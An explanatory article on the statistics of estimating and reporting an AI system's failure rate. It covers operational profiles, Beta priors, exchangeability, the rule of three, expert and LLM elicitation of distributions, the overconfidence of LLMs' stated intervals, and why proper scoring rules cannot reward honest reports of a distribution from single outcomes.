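# How AI systems can report uncertainty about their own failure rates

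## Failure rates, single-case probabilities and uncertainty about a rate

An AI system's failure rate is the share of its runs, over a stated population of uses, in which it errs or misbehaves in a stated way. A language model that answers ten million questions a day with a failure rate of one in ten thousand fails about a thousand times a day. Nobody knows such a rate exactly, but a developer, an outside evaluator or the model itself can estimate it from a sample of test runs and from expectations based on older systems. An estimate reported only as "1%" does not show whether it rests on a hundred runs or ten thousand.

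The difficulty is much older than language models. Doctors face it when a new drug has not yet harmed anyone, and engineers face it with the protection systems of nuclear plants, which rarely act but must work when they do. Most of the mathematics comes from these fields. An AI system differs in that it can make a statement about its own failure rate, and it may run millions of times before anyone revises the estimate.

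The failure rate is easy to confuse with two other quantities. A single-case probability is the probability that one particular run fails, such as the probability that a model's answer to a specific question about Portuguese tax law is wrong. A distribution over the rate, which some writers call second-order uncertainty, gives the probability of each possible value of the failure rate. A developer who writes that a model fails 1% of the time gives one number for the rate. A further statement that the rate has roughly a one in seven chance of being above 2% describes part of the distribution.

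### A rate of what, and over which uses

A model that fails on 0.5% of coding tasks and 5.5% of legal tasks has an overall failure rate of 1% if nine tasks in ten are coding and the rest are legal. If legal work rises to four tasks in ten, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even though the model has not changed.

Software engineers call the missing information an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs that a system receives in real operation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and computes the overall rate as a weighted sum of this kind, with weights that can be fixed or uncertain. Suppose tests had established both rates in the example exactly, but the developer could only guess that legal work will make up between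 10% and 40% of use. The overall rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 2.5%, and further testing of the model would not narrow that range. The broader term "deployment distribution" covers both the mix of inputs and the settings in which the model runs, such as its tools and permissions.

A report of a failure rate also needs to define failure. Conventional software fails when it departs from its specification. Language models have no specification, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability only relative to a chosen definition of failure and a chosen way of scoring. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues similarly that a measured rate of harmful outputs depends on the model, the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and that altering any of the last four "changes the number without changing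 the model at all". For example, a judge who flags borderline answers will find a higher rate than one who flags only clearly harmful ones.

The unit of counting can change the reported failure rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports an agent's results on 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. The agent passed 17 in a single run. But an agent that passes a question once may fail it the next time, and the most probable number of questions with a true pass rate above 90% was only 6. The per-query failure probability is the chance that one fixed input produces a failure under repeated sampling. The failure rate is the average of that probability over the deployment distribution, so a rate of 1% could mean that every input fails one time in a hundred or that one input in a hundred always fails.

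### The single case

Much of the research on whether language models can express doubt concerns single answers. The usual standard is calibration. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration by frequency, so about 45 of every 100 answers that a model gives with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct.

The question about Portuguese tax law is a legal question, a question in Portuguese and perhaps also the fortieth question in a long conversation. The model may fail at a different rate in each of those classes, so it is unclear which rate is the probability of failure on this question. This is the reference class problem, an old puzzle about single-case probabilities. Philosophers usually raise it against those who define probability as frequency, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it troubles the other main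 interpretations as well. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish this puzzle about one individual from the one that can arise when people use statistics and machine learning to predict many individual probabilities systematically. Someone who wants only a failure rate can avoid the puzzle about the individual by stating the deployment distribution, which settles the class, but the answer is then no longer about any particular question.

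### Two models that both report 1%

Suppose Model A and Model B each report a 1% chance of failing on the next run, but the reports are based on different distributions over the failure rate. These can conveniently be written as Beta distributions, a two-parameter family on the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and its probability density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret Beta(a, b) as equivalent to the information from seeing a failures in a + b trials.

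Suppose Model A's report is based on a Beta(1, 99) distribution, equivalent to one failure in 100 runs, and Model B's is based on Beta(100, 9900), equivalent to 100 failures in 10,000 runs.

| | Model A: Beta(1, 99) | Model B: Beta(100, 9900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next run fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 10,000 runs | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of that count | about 99 | about 14 |
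| Probability that the rate exceeds 2% | about 13.5% | below one in a trillion |
| Probability of no failure in the next 1,000 runs | about 9% | about 0.007% |
| Estimate after one further run, if it fails | about 1.98% | about 1.01% |

The standard deviations come from adding two sources of variance. The first is chance. Even if the rate were known to be exactly 1%, the count would vary, with a variance of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and a standard deviation of about 10. The second is uncertainty about the rate, which contributes n(n − 1) times the variance of the Beta distribution, or about 9,801 for Model A and about 99 for Model B. The variance from chance grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the variance from uncertainty about the rate grows roughly with the square of that number, so at ten million runs nearly all the uncertainty about the number of failures comes from uncertainty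 about the rate.

Model A is the one with a serious chance of a rate above 2%, but the row on clean runs shows that it also has by far the better chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure. Both are possible because a wide distribution includes very low rates as well as high ones. This matters for anyone who follows Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in defining reliability as the probability of a failure-free stretch of future tasks, because that probability depends on the whole distribution, not on the 1% alone.

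A developer can find the expected failure rate without the distribution, by averaging the model's stated chance of failure on each of the 10,000 runs. This works even if the runs depend on one another, so 10,000 chances of 1% make 100 expected failures. Calculating the spread also requires the probability that both runs fail for every pair of runs, which can't be worked out from a list of single-case probabilities. If the runs were independent, that probability would be 0.01%. For Model A it is 1% × 1.98%, nearly twice as much, because one failure is a reason to expect more. The list of single-case probabilities is the same in both cases, with 1% for every run.

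The spread of a model's confidences across inputs also doesn't measure uncertainty about its failure rate. For example, a model might correctly assign a 2% chance of failure to each input in one half of its inputs and 0% to each in the other half. Its confidences vary, but its failure rate on an even mix of the two is 1%, with no uncertainty about that rate.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of complete dependence. The paper is about AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks in several steps, and in the example one hidden variable decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. Applied to failures, this would mean that all 10,000 runs fail with probability 1%, and otherwise none does. Each run still has a 1% chance of failing, and the expected count is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995.

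### Exchangeable runs and de Finetti's theorem

People can observe a system's runs but not its failure rate. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) sets out the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's explanation of why a person's beliefs about runs should still include a distribution over that rate. De Finetti held that "probability does not exist" except as somebody's degree of belief.

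Someone treats runs as exchangeable if they think the order carries no information, so that sequences of the same length with the same number of failures are equally probable. For example, if 1 is a failure and 0 is a success, they give 011, 101 and 110 the same probability. De Finetti proved that anyone who believes this about a sequence that could go on indefinitely acts as if there were an unknown failure rate, with a distribution over it, and as if the runs were independent given that rate. They don't have to assume the rate or the distribution, because both follow from exchangeability. In the 1974 preface that appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti called the result a bridge between the subjective approach to probability and the older one.

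Model A is equivalent to an urn that starts with 1 red ball, representing a failure, and 99 black ones. After each random draw, we return the ball along with another of the same colour. The urn has no fixed rate of red because its composition changes at every draw, but the draws are exchangeable, and their probabilities exactly match those of a coin with an unknown bias and a Beta(1, 99) distribution over that bias. After one red draw, the urn holds 2 red balls in 101, which gives the 1.98% in the table. Model B is the same kind of urn but starts with 100 red balls and 9,900 black ones, so one more red ball barely changes the proportion. In general, r failures in n runs turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

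The urn also shows that exchangeable runs need not be independent. If the runs were independent with a known rate, past runs would give no information about future ones. Past runs are informative because the rate is unknown, which makes the runs dependent on one another.

In practice, runs can fail to be exchangeable for several reasons. One is that users change. If the law firms arrive in March, a run from April is not interchangeable with a run from January. Developers also change the model. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, allow a constant rate for an unchanging vehicle under unchanging conditions, but note that discovering a serious failure would force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. Exchangeability can also fail when memory carries over between tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and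 colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh session, because in long conversations and agentic work the outcome of one task affects the next.

Runs from copies of one model that share a flaw can still be exchangeable, as in the all-or-nothing example above, where the distribution puts 99% on a failure rate of zero and 1% on a rate of one. But the shared flaw makes the runs dependent, and people often assume independence when they multiply single-run probabilities together. Exchangeability also fails if the flaw affects clusters of runs, such as those of every copy that uses one customer's broken tool, because it then matters which runs belong to that customer. Analysts can instead treat runs as exchangeable only within a group or a version, with a separate rate for each and some assumption about how those rates relate. That assumption strongly affects the estimated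 rate for a new version that has few runs of its own.

### A test with no failures

Tests for a rare failure most often find no failures. The observed failure rate is then zero, and the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, shrinks to 0 ± 0. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable in small samples even when the observed rate isn't zero. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time at a sample size of 100.

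If n independent runs each fail with probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A better upper bound on p after n runs without a failure is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients.

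*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate plain English into a formal engineering language and corrects the output until it passes a checker. All 604 test cases eventually passed, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%. The paper applies this bound only to cases from the same mixture of four underlying models, not to arbitrary inputs.

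Under this rule, establishing a low failure rate takes a discouraging number of clean runs. A bound of 1% requires about 300 (299 by the exact formula, as Kaur calculates). A bound of one in a million requires about three million, all independent, drawn from the deployment distribution and correctly scored. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Independence matters in practice because no number of tests run before a certain date will reveal a flaw that appears only after it.

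An upper confidence bound on a failure rate is computed by a method whose result falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions. In the statement "We are 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%", that share is 5%, and it describes the method rather than a distribution over the rate, although the wording suggests otherwise. For failure-free driving, Zhao and colleagues distinguish this classical meaning from the Bayesian one and call the two "radically different". The classical claim is that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The Bayesian claim is that, given the test and one's prior beliefs, the probability that the rate is below the bound is 95%.

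If Model A and Model B each complete 300 runs without a failure, the confidence bound is 1% for both, because it doesn't use prior beliefs. Model A's distribution becomes Beta(1, 399), and the probability of a rate above 1% falls from 37% to about 1.8%. Model B's becomes Beta(100, 10200), and the same probability falls from about 49% to about 37%. The new runs change Model A's distribution more because its prior carries the weight of only a hundred runs, compared with ten thousand for Model B's.

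The confusion probably persists because the numbers match in one case. If the starting distribution is uniform, Beta(1, 1), the 95% point of the updated distribution after n clean runs is about 3/(n + 1). But a uniform start gives even odds that the failure rate is above 50%, which is absurd for any product about to be released. No starting distribution is neutral when the data contain no failures, and other supposedly neutral choices give different answers. Beta(0.5, 0.5), also common, puts the 95% point nearer 1.9/n, and Winkler and colleagues show that symmetric choices with still smaller parameters can push it arbitrarily close to zero.

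Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that uses existing knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays. Its predecessor caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and the new agent has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues start from a Beta distribution whose mean is the old agent's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Updating on the 167 patients lowers the mean to 0.022% and the 95th percentile to 0.11%.

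That is a large improvement from little data. Even at the old risk, 167 patients in a row would escape a reaction about 78% of the time. The improvement comes mostly from the shape of the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), which gives a probability of about two in three that the risk is below one in a million before any patient is tested. A doctor could sincerely agree to the prior's mean and 95% point and still be startled by that probability. Informed priors are still the right idea, but agreeing on two numbers does not determine the part of the distribution that covers rare failures.

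Their warning about the bound itself is harder to dispute. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives 3/13,000 as an upper bound on the test's false-positive rate. Treating that bound as the rate gives a probability below 2% that the child is ill. Using the mean of an informed distribution for the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. The seemingly cautious bound overstates the rate of false alarms and so makes a real illness look less likely.

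## Asking an expert or a model for a distribution over a rate

When a system is new, most knowledge of its failure rate comes from experience with similar systems. Elicitation means asking people for this knowledge and turning their answers into a probability distribution. Nuclear engineers needed it early because the accidents that worried them most had never happened.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. It separates frequency from probability to bring uncertainty into the definition. A frequency is something one could in principle count, such as the share of attempts on which an emergency pump fails to start. A probability is a degree of belief, and it can be a belief about a frequency. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that the pump fails on fewer than 1 attempt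 in 1,000, which gives part of a distribution over the pump's failure rate.

Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, called a distribution over a rate a "probability of frequency" and listed variability as a separate concept. Engineers can reduce their uncertainty about one pump's failure rate by testing it, but if identical pumps fail at different rates in different plants, that variation remains however much the engineers learn.

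### The Sheffield protocol

According to Oakley's *Expert elicitation*, it is hard for an expert to think about uncertainty without being far too confident or far too cautious, and hard for a statistician to build a whole distribution from a few simple judgements. Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of protocols and templates for elicitation. Gosling's *SHELF* (2018) describes a facilitator who guides a group of experts as they share information and work towards a consensus. With minor changes, the protocol also works with one expert.

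*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for use in healthcare, including SHELF and Cooke's classical method. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

### Quantiles

In the quantile format, the expert gives points on the cumulative distribution, which shows the probability that the rate lies below each value. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a British defence research report, lists four techniques for a single expert. In the bisection method, she gives the median, which the rate is equally likely to be above or below, and then splits each half into two equally likely parts. In the tertile method, she gives two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. In the probability method, the facilitator names a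 value and she gives the probability that the rate is below it. In the trial roulette method, she distributes chips over bins in proportion to the probability that the rate falls in each.

The statistician then picks a family of distributions and fits it to these points. SHELF does this by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the expert's cumulative probabilities and the fitted ones (Pitcan, 2026, *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*). According to MaRDI's catalogue entry, *SHELF*, the expert then sees the fitted percentiles, which gives her a chance to object.

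Suppose an engineer gives a median of 1 in 10,000 for a model's failure rate and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. The log-normal distribution is a natural choice for a quantity that could vary over several orders of magnitude. Under this distribution, the logarithm of the rate is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median gives μ = ln(0.0001), or about −9.21. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The mean failure rate is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 2.7 in 10,000. The expected number of failures in a million runs is therefore about 266, although multiplying the median by a million gives only 100.

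The difference comes from the upper tail. Rates above 1 in 1,000 have a 5% probability but account for about 40% of the expected failures.

As with the contrast agent, two numbers don't determine the tail of the distribution, and other families fit the engineer's answers equally well. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters of about 0.44 and 1,767 has the same median and 95th percentile.

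| | Log-normal | Beta(0.44, 1767) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected failures in a million runs | 266 | about 250 |
| Probability that the rate is below 1 in a million | 0.05% | 7% |
| Probability that the rate is above 1% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 500 million |

The expected counts nearly agree, but the chance of a disastrous rate above 1% differs by a factor of more than 200,000.

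Asking the engineer about rates above 1% may not help much. Pitcan notes that an expert who is asked how plausible she finds a value she considers impossible "supplies no usable information at all". The bisection and tertile methods avoid such questions by staying near the middle of the distribution, but the shape of the tail then depends on the chosen family of distributions. With the roulette method, if each bin covers one percentage point, every chip for a rare failure goes into the first bin, so the bin edges need to be powers of ten or something similar.

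Small mistakes about percentiles also matter. If the engineer's 1 in 1,000 is really her 90th percentile, the log-normal fit gives about 500 expected failures in a million runs instead of 266. If it is her 99th, the fit gives about 163.

### Mean and spread

The expert can instead state a mean m and a standard deviation s. For a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 and a = m(a + b). In an example from *bayprior*, a software package for clinical trials (Penn, 2026), an expert expects a drug to work in 35% of patients, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then a + b = 21.75, and the distribution is Beta(7.61, 14.14).

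This works well for a response rate of 35%. For the engineer's rare failure, the log-normal distribution has a mean of 2.7 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 6.6 in 10,000. Someone who fits a normal distribution to only those two numbers will put about a third of the probability on negative failure rates. A Beta distribution rules out negative rates, but the fitted one has a median of about 1.5 in 100,000, nearly seven times lower than the median the engineer gave.

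The format also assumes that the expert knows which average and which spread to give. An engineer who gives her median when asked for the mean understates the expected failures by more than half. The standard deviation is even easier to misread. If a million test runs find a rate of 1 in 10,000, the standard error of that estimate is 1 in 100,000. An engineer thinking of a test that size may report this figure, even though her uncertainty about an untested system is 66 times larger.

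### An equivalent past sample

Some experts find it easier to say that they feel as if they had seen 2 failures in 500 runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's reading of the Beta distribution turns this statement into Beta(2, 498), with a mean of 0.4% and a 95th percentile of about 0.95%. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) instead treats Beta(5, 5) as equivalent to having seen 4 heads and 4 tails, because the imaginary tosses update a uniform distribution. By that convention, the same statement becomes Beta(3, 499), which raises the mean by half, to 0.6%, and the 95th percentile to about 1.25%.

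The conventions differ most when the imaginary sample contains no failures. For "none in 10,000 runs", one convention gives Beta(0, 10000), which is not a probability distribution, and the other gives a distribution with a mean of about 1 in 10,000.

The format also ties the expert's best guess to her uncertainty. For small rates, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median depends only on the number of imagined failures. With 2 failures, the ratio is about 2.8. Nobody would say unprompted that they felt as if they had seen 0.44 failures in about 1,770 runs, but the engineer would have to say this to express her ratio of 10.

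Experts may also count experience that is only partly relevant. For example, an engineer who watched the previous version of a model fail 4 times in 10,000 runs might treat those as runs of the new version. Penn's package includes the power prior, which weights old data by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.05, the old runs count as 0.2 failures in 500. Choosing the factor requires judging how similar the two versions are.

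### A predicted count of failures

An expert who has never thought about distributions over rates may still have a good idea of how many complaints to expect next month. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) distinguishes structural elicitation, which asks about the parameter, from predictive elicitation, which asks about outcomes. Experts usually understand questions about outcomes better, but their answers to these questions often constrain the distribution less.

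To turn a predicted count into a distribution over the rate, the statistician has to remove the variation that would occur even if the rate were known. Suppose an engineer expects 20 failures in the next 100,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 15. The mean rate is 2 in 10,000. The variance of the count is 15² = 225, and about 20 of that is due to chance. Dividing the remaining 205 by about 100,000² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation for the rate of 1.4 in 10,000. The formulas for the mean and spread then give roughly Beta(1.95, 9751).

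An answer of "20, give or take 4" has a variance of 16, which is less than chance alone would produce. Subtracting the chance variance therefore gives a negative number, so no distribution over the rate fits the answer. Someone thinking only of her best guess can easily make this mistake, but the calculation exposes it.

A question about future failures has to cover many runs to distinguish between distributions over the rate. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the link for k repeated outcomes in two steps, drawing a probability from the distribution and then using it to draw a binomial count. A prediction for one run can't separate distributions with the same mean, as Models A and B showed, and even a thousand runs are too few for a rare failure. Under the log-normal distribution in the worked example, the probability of no failures in 1,000 runs is about 83%,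 the same as for someone certain that the rate is 1.9 in 10,000. For a million runs, the log-normal distribution gives a 90% range of roughly 10 to 1,000 failures, while certainty about the rate gives a range of about 167 to 213.

Bockting and Bürkner recommend repeating the fit from different starting points to find several distributions that all match the expert's answers, and asking the expert whether any look implausible. Penn reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, in draft guidance from 2026, similarly expects companies to show that a trial's conclusions survive changes to the starting distribution.

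A common safeguard against the expert being badly wrong is to mix her distribution with a vague one, which has a weight of 20% in Penn's example. When failures are rare, the vague distribution would have to spread its probability across orders of magnitude. If it is uniform from 0 to 1, even a 1% weight raises the expected failures in the worked example from 266 to about 5,300 per million.

### Distributions from language models

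A language model can answer the same questions in seconds, and its training covers more text than any panel of experts has read. Huang asked Gemini 2.5 to convert three verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta distributions. "No information" became Beta(1, 1), a confident belief that the coin was fair became Beta(5, 5), and near-certainty of a strong bias towards heads became Beta(18, 2). These have sensible shapes, but Beta(5, 5) gives a 95% range of about 21% to 79% for the chance of heads, which is wide for a belief described as "quite confident". The experiment tests whether a model can translate a stated belief into parameters, not whether the belief is accurate.

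Huang also combined distributions from two Gemini agents with opposite suspicions about a coin, using logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of the densities. Linear pooling takes an ordinary average. The choice matters a lot for rare failures. Suppose two experts give log-normal distributions of the same width as the engineer's, with medians of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Linear pooling gives about 134 expected failures in a million runs, and logarithmic pooling gives about 27. Penn warns that pooling can hide disagreement when the distributions barely overlap, and in that case reporting both distributions seems better than averaging them.

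Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT how strongly various factors affect heart disease and the strength of concrete, then compared the answers with data. Each model had to propose a moderately informative set of distributions and a weaker, wider set, justify both and state its confidence in each. The models got the direction of the effects right but often got the width of the distributions wrong. On heart disease, all three put 60% or 65% confidence in the narrower set, but the wider sets from Claude and Gemini agreed better with the data. On concrete, the narrower sets from Claude and Gemini did better, while ChatGPT's was far too narrow.

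Some of the disagreement may come from unrepresentative data. In the heart data, 46% of patients had the disease, far more than in the general population, so a model's estimate could be accurate for the population and still disagree with the sample. Likewise, a correct estimate of a failure rate for ordinary users could differ from the rate on a test set that contains mostly hard cases.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test. To get quantities with known values that a model was unlikely to have memorised, Renda and colleagues computed averages for randomly chosen subgroups in public datasets on health, jobs and company finance. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. For each of 178 such statistics, a model chose a normal, log-normal or Beta distribution and supplied its parameters. Renda and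 colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and compared them with a statistician who started from a nearly flat distribution and saw a few real data points.

The paper summarises the models' distributions as worth about five data points, but the result for o4-mini varied by subject. Its estimate beat that of a statistician with five data points on 74% of health statistics, 51% of finance statistics and 37% of job statistics. Against a statistician with 30 data points, the figures were 38%, 51% and 9%. The distributions were more useful as a starting point. When o4-mini's distribution and a flat one were each updated on the same five data points, o4-mini's led to the better estimate about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

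The "five data points" figure doesn't apply to failure rates. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, five runs will almost certainly all succeed, and a statistician who started from a uniform distribution would then estimate a failure rate of 1 in 7, which is less accurate than almost any informed guess.

Renda and colleagues also tried asking o4-mini and GPT-4o for parameters, for quantiles, and for a mean and standard deviation, three of the formats above. The choice of format made no important difference to accuracy or calibration. This is some evidence that the format matters less than what the model knows, at least for ordinary quantities such as weights and salaries.

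Mistakes are easier to make when rates are very small. The prompt for log-normal parameters includes a long warning that μ is on a logarithmic scale, because entering 30 for a value of $30 gives a median of about $10 trillion. The same mistake with a failure rate of 0.0001 would give a median slightly above 100%.

### Whether the stated intervals contain the truth

A model's 95% intervals are calibrated if about 95% of them contain the true value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality, and jobs and pay, many of them about the percentage of a group with some characteristic. The 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value about 43% of the time, compared with 10%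 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning before answering did not consistently improve the results.

The wording may explain part of this. A model could take "95% confidence interval", the term used in a sample question, to mean the sampling error of a survey. For a group of 500 people, of whom 20% have the characteristic, that error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, regardless of how much the model knows about the group. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, found signs of this confusion in GPT-4o. They asked it to predict 2,096 correlations, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true correlation 49% of the time, and the standard deviation was exactly 0.1 in 74% of cases.

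They then gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of variables with meaningless names, so it could know nothing about them. It answered 0.1 for 46 of the pairs, which is roughly the sampling error of a correlation near zero in a sample of 100. When asked what sample size it had assumed, GPT-4o said 100 every time. A model's account of its own assumptions is weak evidence, but it is hard to explain the answers for the meaningless names as a considered estimate of how little it knew.

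Clearer wording doesn't solve the problem, though. Renda and colleagues explicitly told their models to express uncertainty about the population value, not the variation between individuals. The distributions were still too narrow for health and finance, but too wide for jobs.

Newer models are also overconfident. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate causal effects from data rather than from memory, found that interval calibration was the weakest area for every model. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time.

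The evidence closest to rare failures comes from questions about orders of magnitude. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models on Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it claimed 90%, 59% when it claimed 95% and 64% when it claimed 99%. A developer who asks such a model for a 99% bound to be cautious gets little more protection than from a 90% bound.

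Overconfident intervals can make the expected number of failures much too low. Suppose the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 in the worked example came from a model whose 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time, with misses split evenly between the two sides. The upper end is then the 85th percentile rather than the 95th. With the same median, the log-normal fit gives nearly 1,200 expected failures in a million runs instead of 266.

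Models may miss more often in one direction than the other, and the studies disagree about which. Renda and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate. Hobor and colleagues used different questions from the same US health survey and found underestimates, with a median answer of 18% where the true median was 40%. The difference in questions may explain the disagreement, but a developer can't assume that a model will err on the safe side.

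The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words sometimes imply more uncertainty than the interval it writes. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from these probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, and coverage at the 95% level rose from 59% to 89%. With a similar method for GPT-4o, Gong and Castro Fernandez got 60% coverage, which rose to 89% after they tuned the width on 300 correlations with known values. A uniform distribution over all possible correlations achieved 92% without using any knowledge, so good coverage is only useful if the intervals are also reasonably narrow.

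Hobor and colleagues instead widened each stated interval by a multiplier learned from questions with known answers, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The corrected interval extends on each side of the estimate by the stated width times the multiplier. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, so the corrected intervals were typically four to ten times as wide as the originals. Intervals for a failure rate would have to be widened on a logarithmic scale to avoid negative values. On a linear scale, a multiplier of 2 would turn an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a stated range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, into a range from about −0.2% to 0.2%.

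## Scoring a reported distribution: why one outcome is not enough

Hobor and colleagues could correct their models' intervals because they had questions with known answers. A new system's true failure rate is unknown, so a tester has to score the reported distribution using only the outcomes of runs. One outcome per report is not enough. Ordinary scoring methods work with several outcomes from runs that share the same failure rate, but they need many runs when failures are rare.

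### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. In the Brier score, a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability, so lower is better. If a reporter believes that a run will fail with probability q but states r, its expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

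The last term doesn't depend on r, and (r − q)² is smallest when r = q. The reporter therefore gets its best expected score by stating its true belief, which makes the scoring rule proper. The Brier score is also strictly proper, because any other statement has a worse expected score.

The absolute difference between the outcome and the reported probability r is not a proper score. If someone believes the probability is 1%, their expected score is 0.01 + 0.98r, which is lowest at r = 0. A developer who trained a model on this rule would teach it to report 0% for every rare failure.

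*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that the rule should apply to a probability that the model states, rather than to its next-word probabilities. If a coin favours heads, the paper points out, a model trained to predict correctly should always answer "heads", so its next-word probability for "heads" can approach 100% however slight the bias. If 1% of runs fail, such a model should likewise answer "no" every time it is asked whether a run will fail.

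### One outcome depends only on the mean

Suppose a reporter states a distribution Q over the failure rate and a tester then makes one run. Any scoring rule has only two possible results for that statement, L(Q, failure) and L(Q, success). If the distribution that the reporter actually believes has mean m, the reporter expects the run to fail with probability m. Its expected score is

m × L(Q, failure) + (1 − m) × L(Q, success).

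The believed distribution affects the expected score only through its mean. Models A and B from the earlier example both have a mean of 1%, so any given statement has the same expected score for both. If a rule gave Model A a strictly better expected score for stating Beta(1, 99) than for stating Beta(100, 9900), it would do the same for Model B. Model B's expected score would then be better if it misreported, so no rule can be strictly proper for both models.

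Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied this problem in machine learning, where several popular methods train a network to output a distribution over probabilities from data with one outcome per input. They concluded that no loss function seems to reward honesty about such distributions as proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. In the January 2023 version, their formal theorem is stronger: even a merely proper rule is impossible under either of two conditions. The first is roughly that the rule is continuous and always gives a better score to the distribution with the higher mean probability for what happened. This seems too strong, because the Brier score of the distribution's mean meets that condition and is proper, although it ignores the distribution's width. The weaker claim that no rule is strictly proper is the one that matters here, and it follows from the argument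 above.

One natural scoring rule averages the Brier score over the reported distribution. This average equals the Brier score of the mean plus the distribution's variance, so a reporter does best by claiming to know the failure rate exactly. Designers of training methods often counter this by penalizing narrow distributions, but the width of the reported distribution then depends on the size of the penalty they chose.

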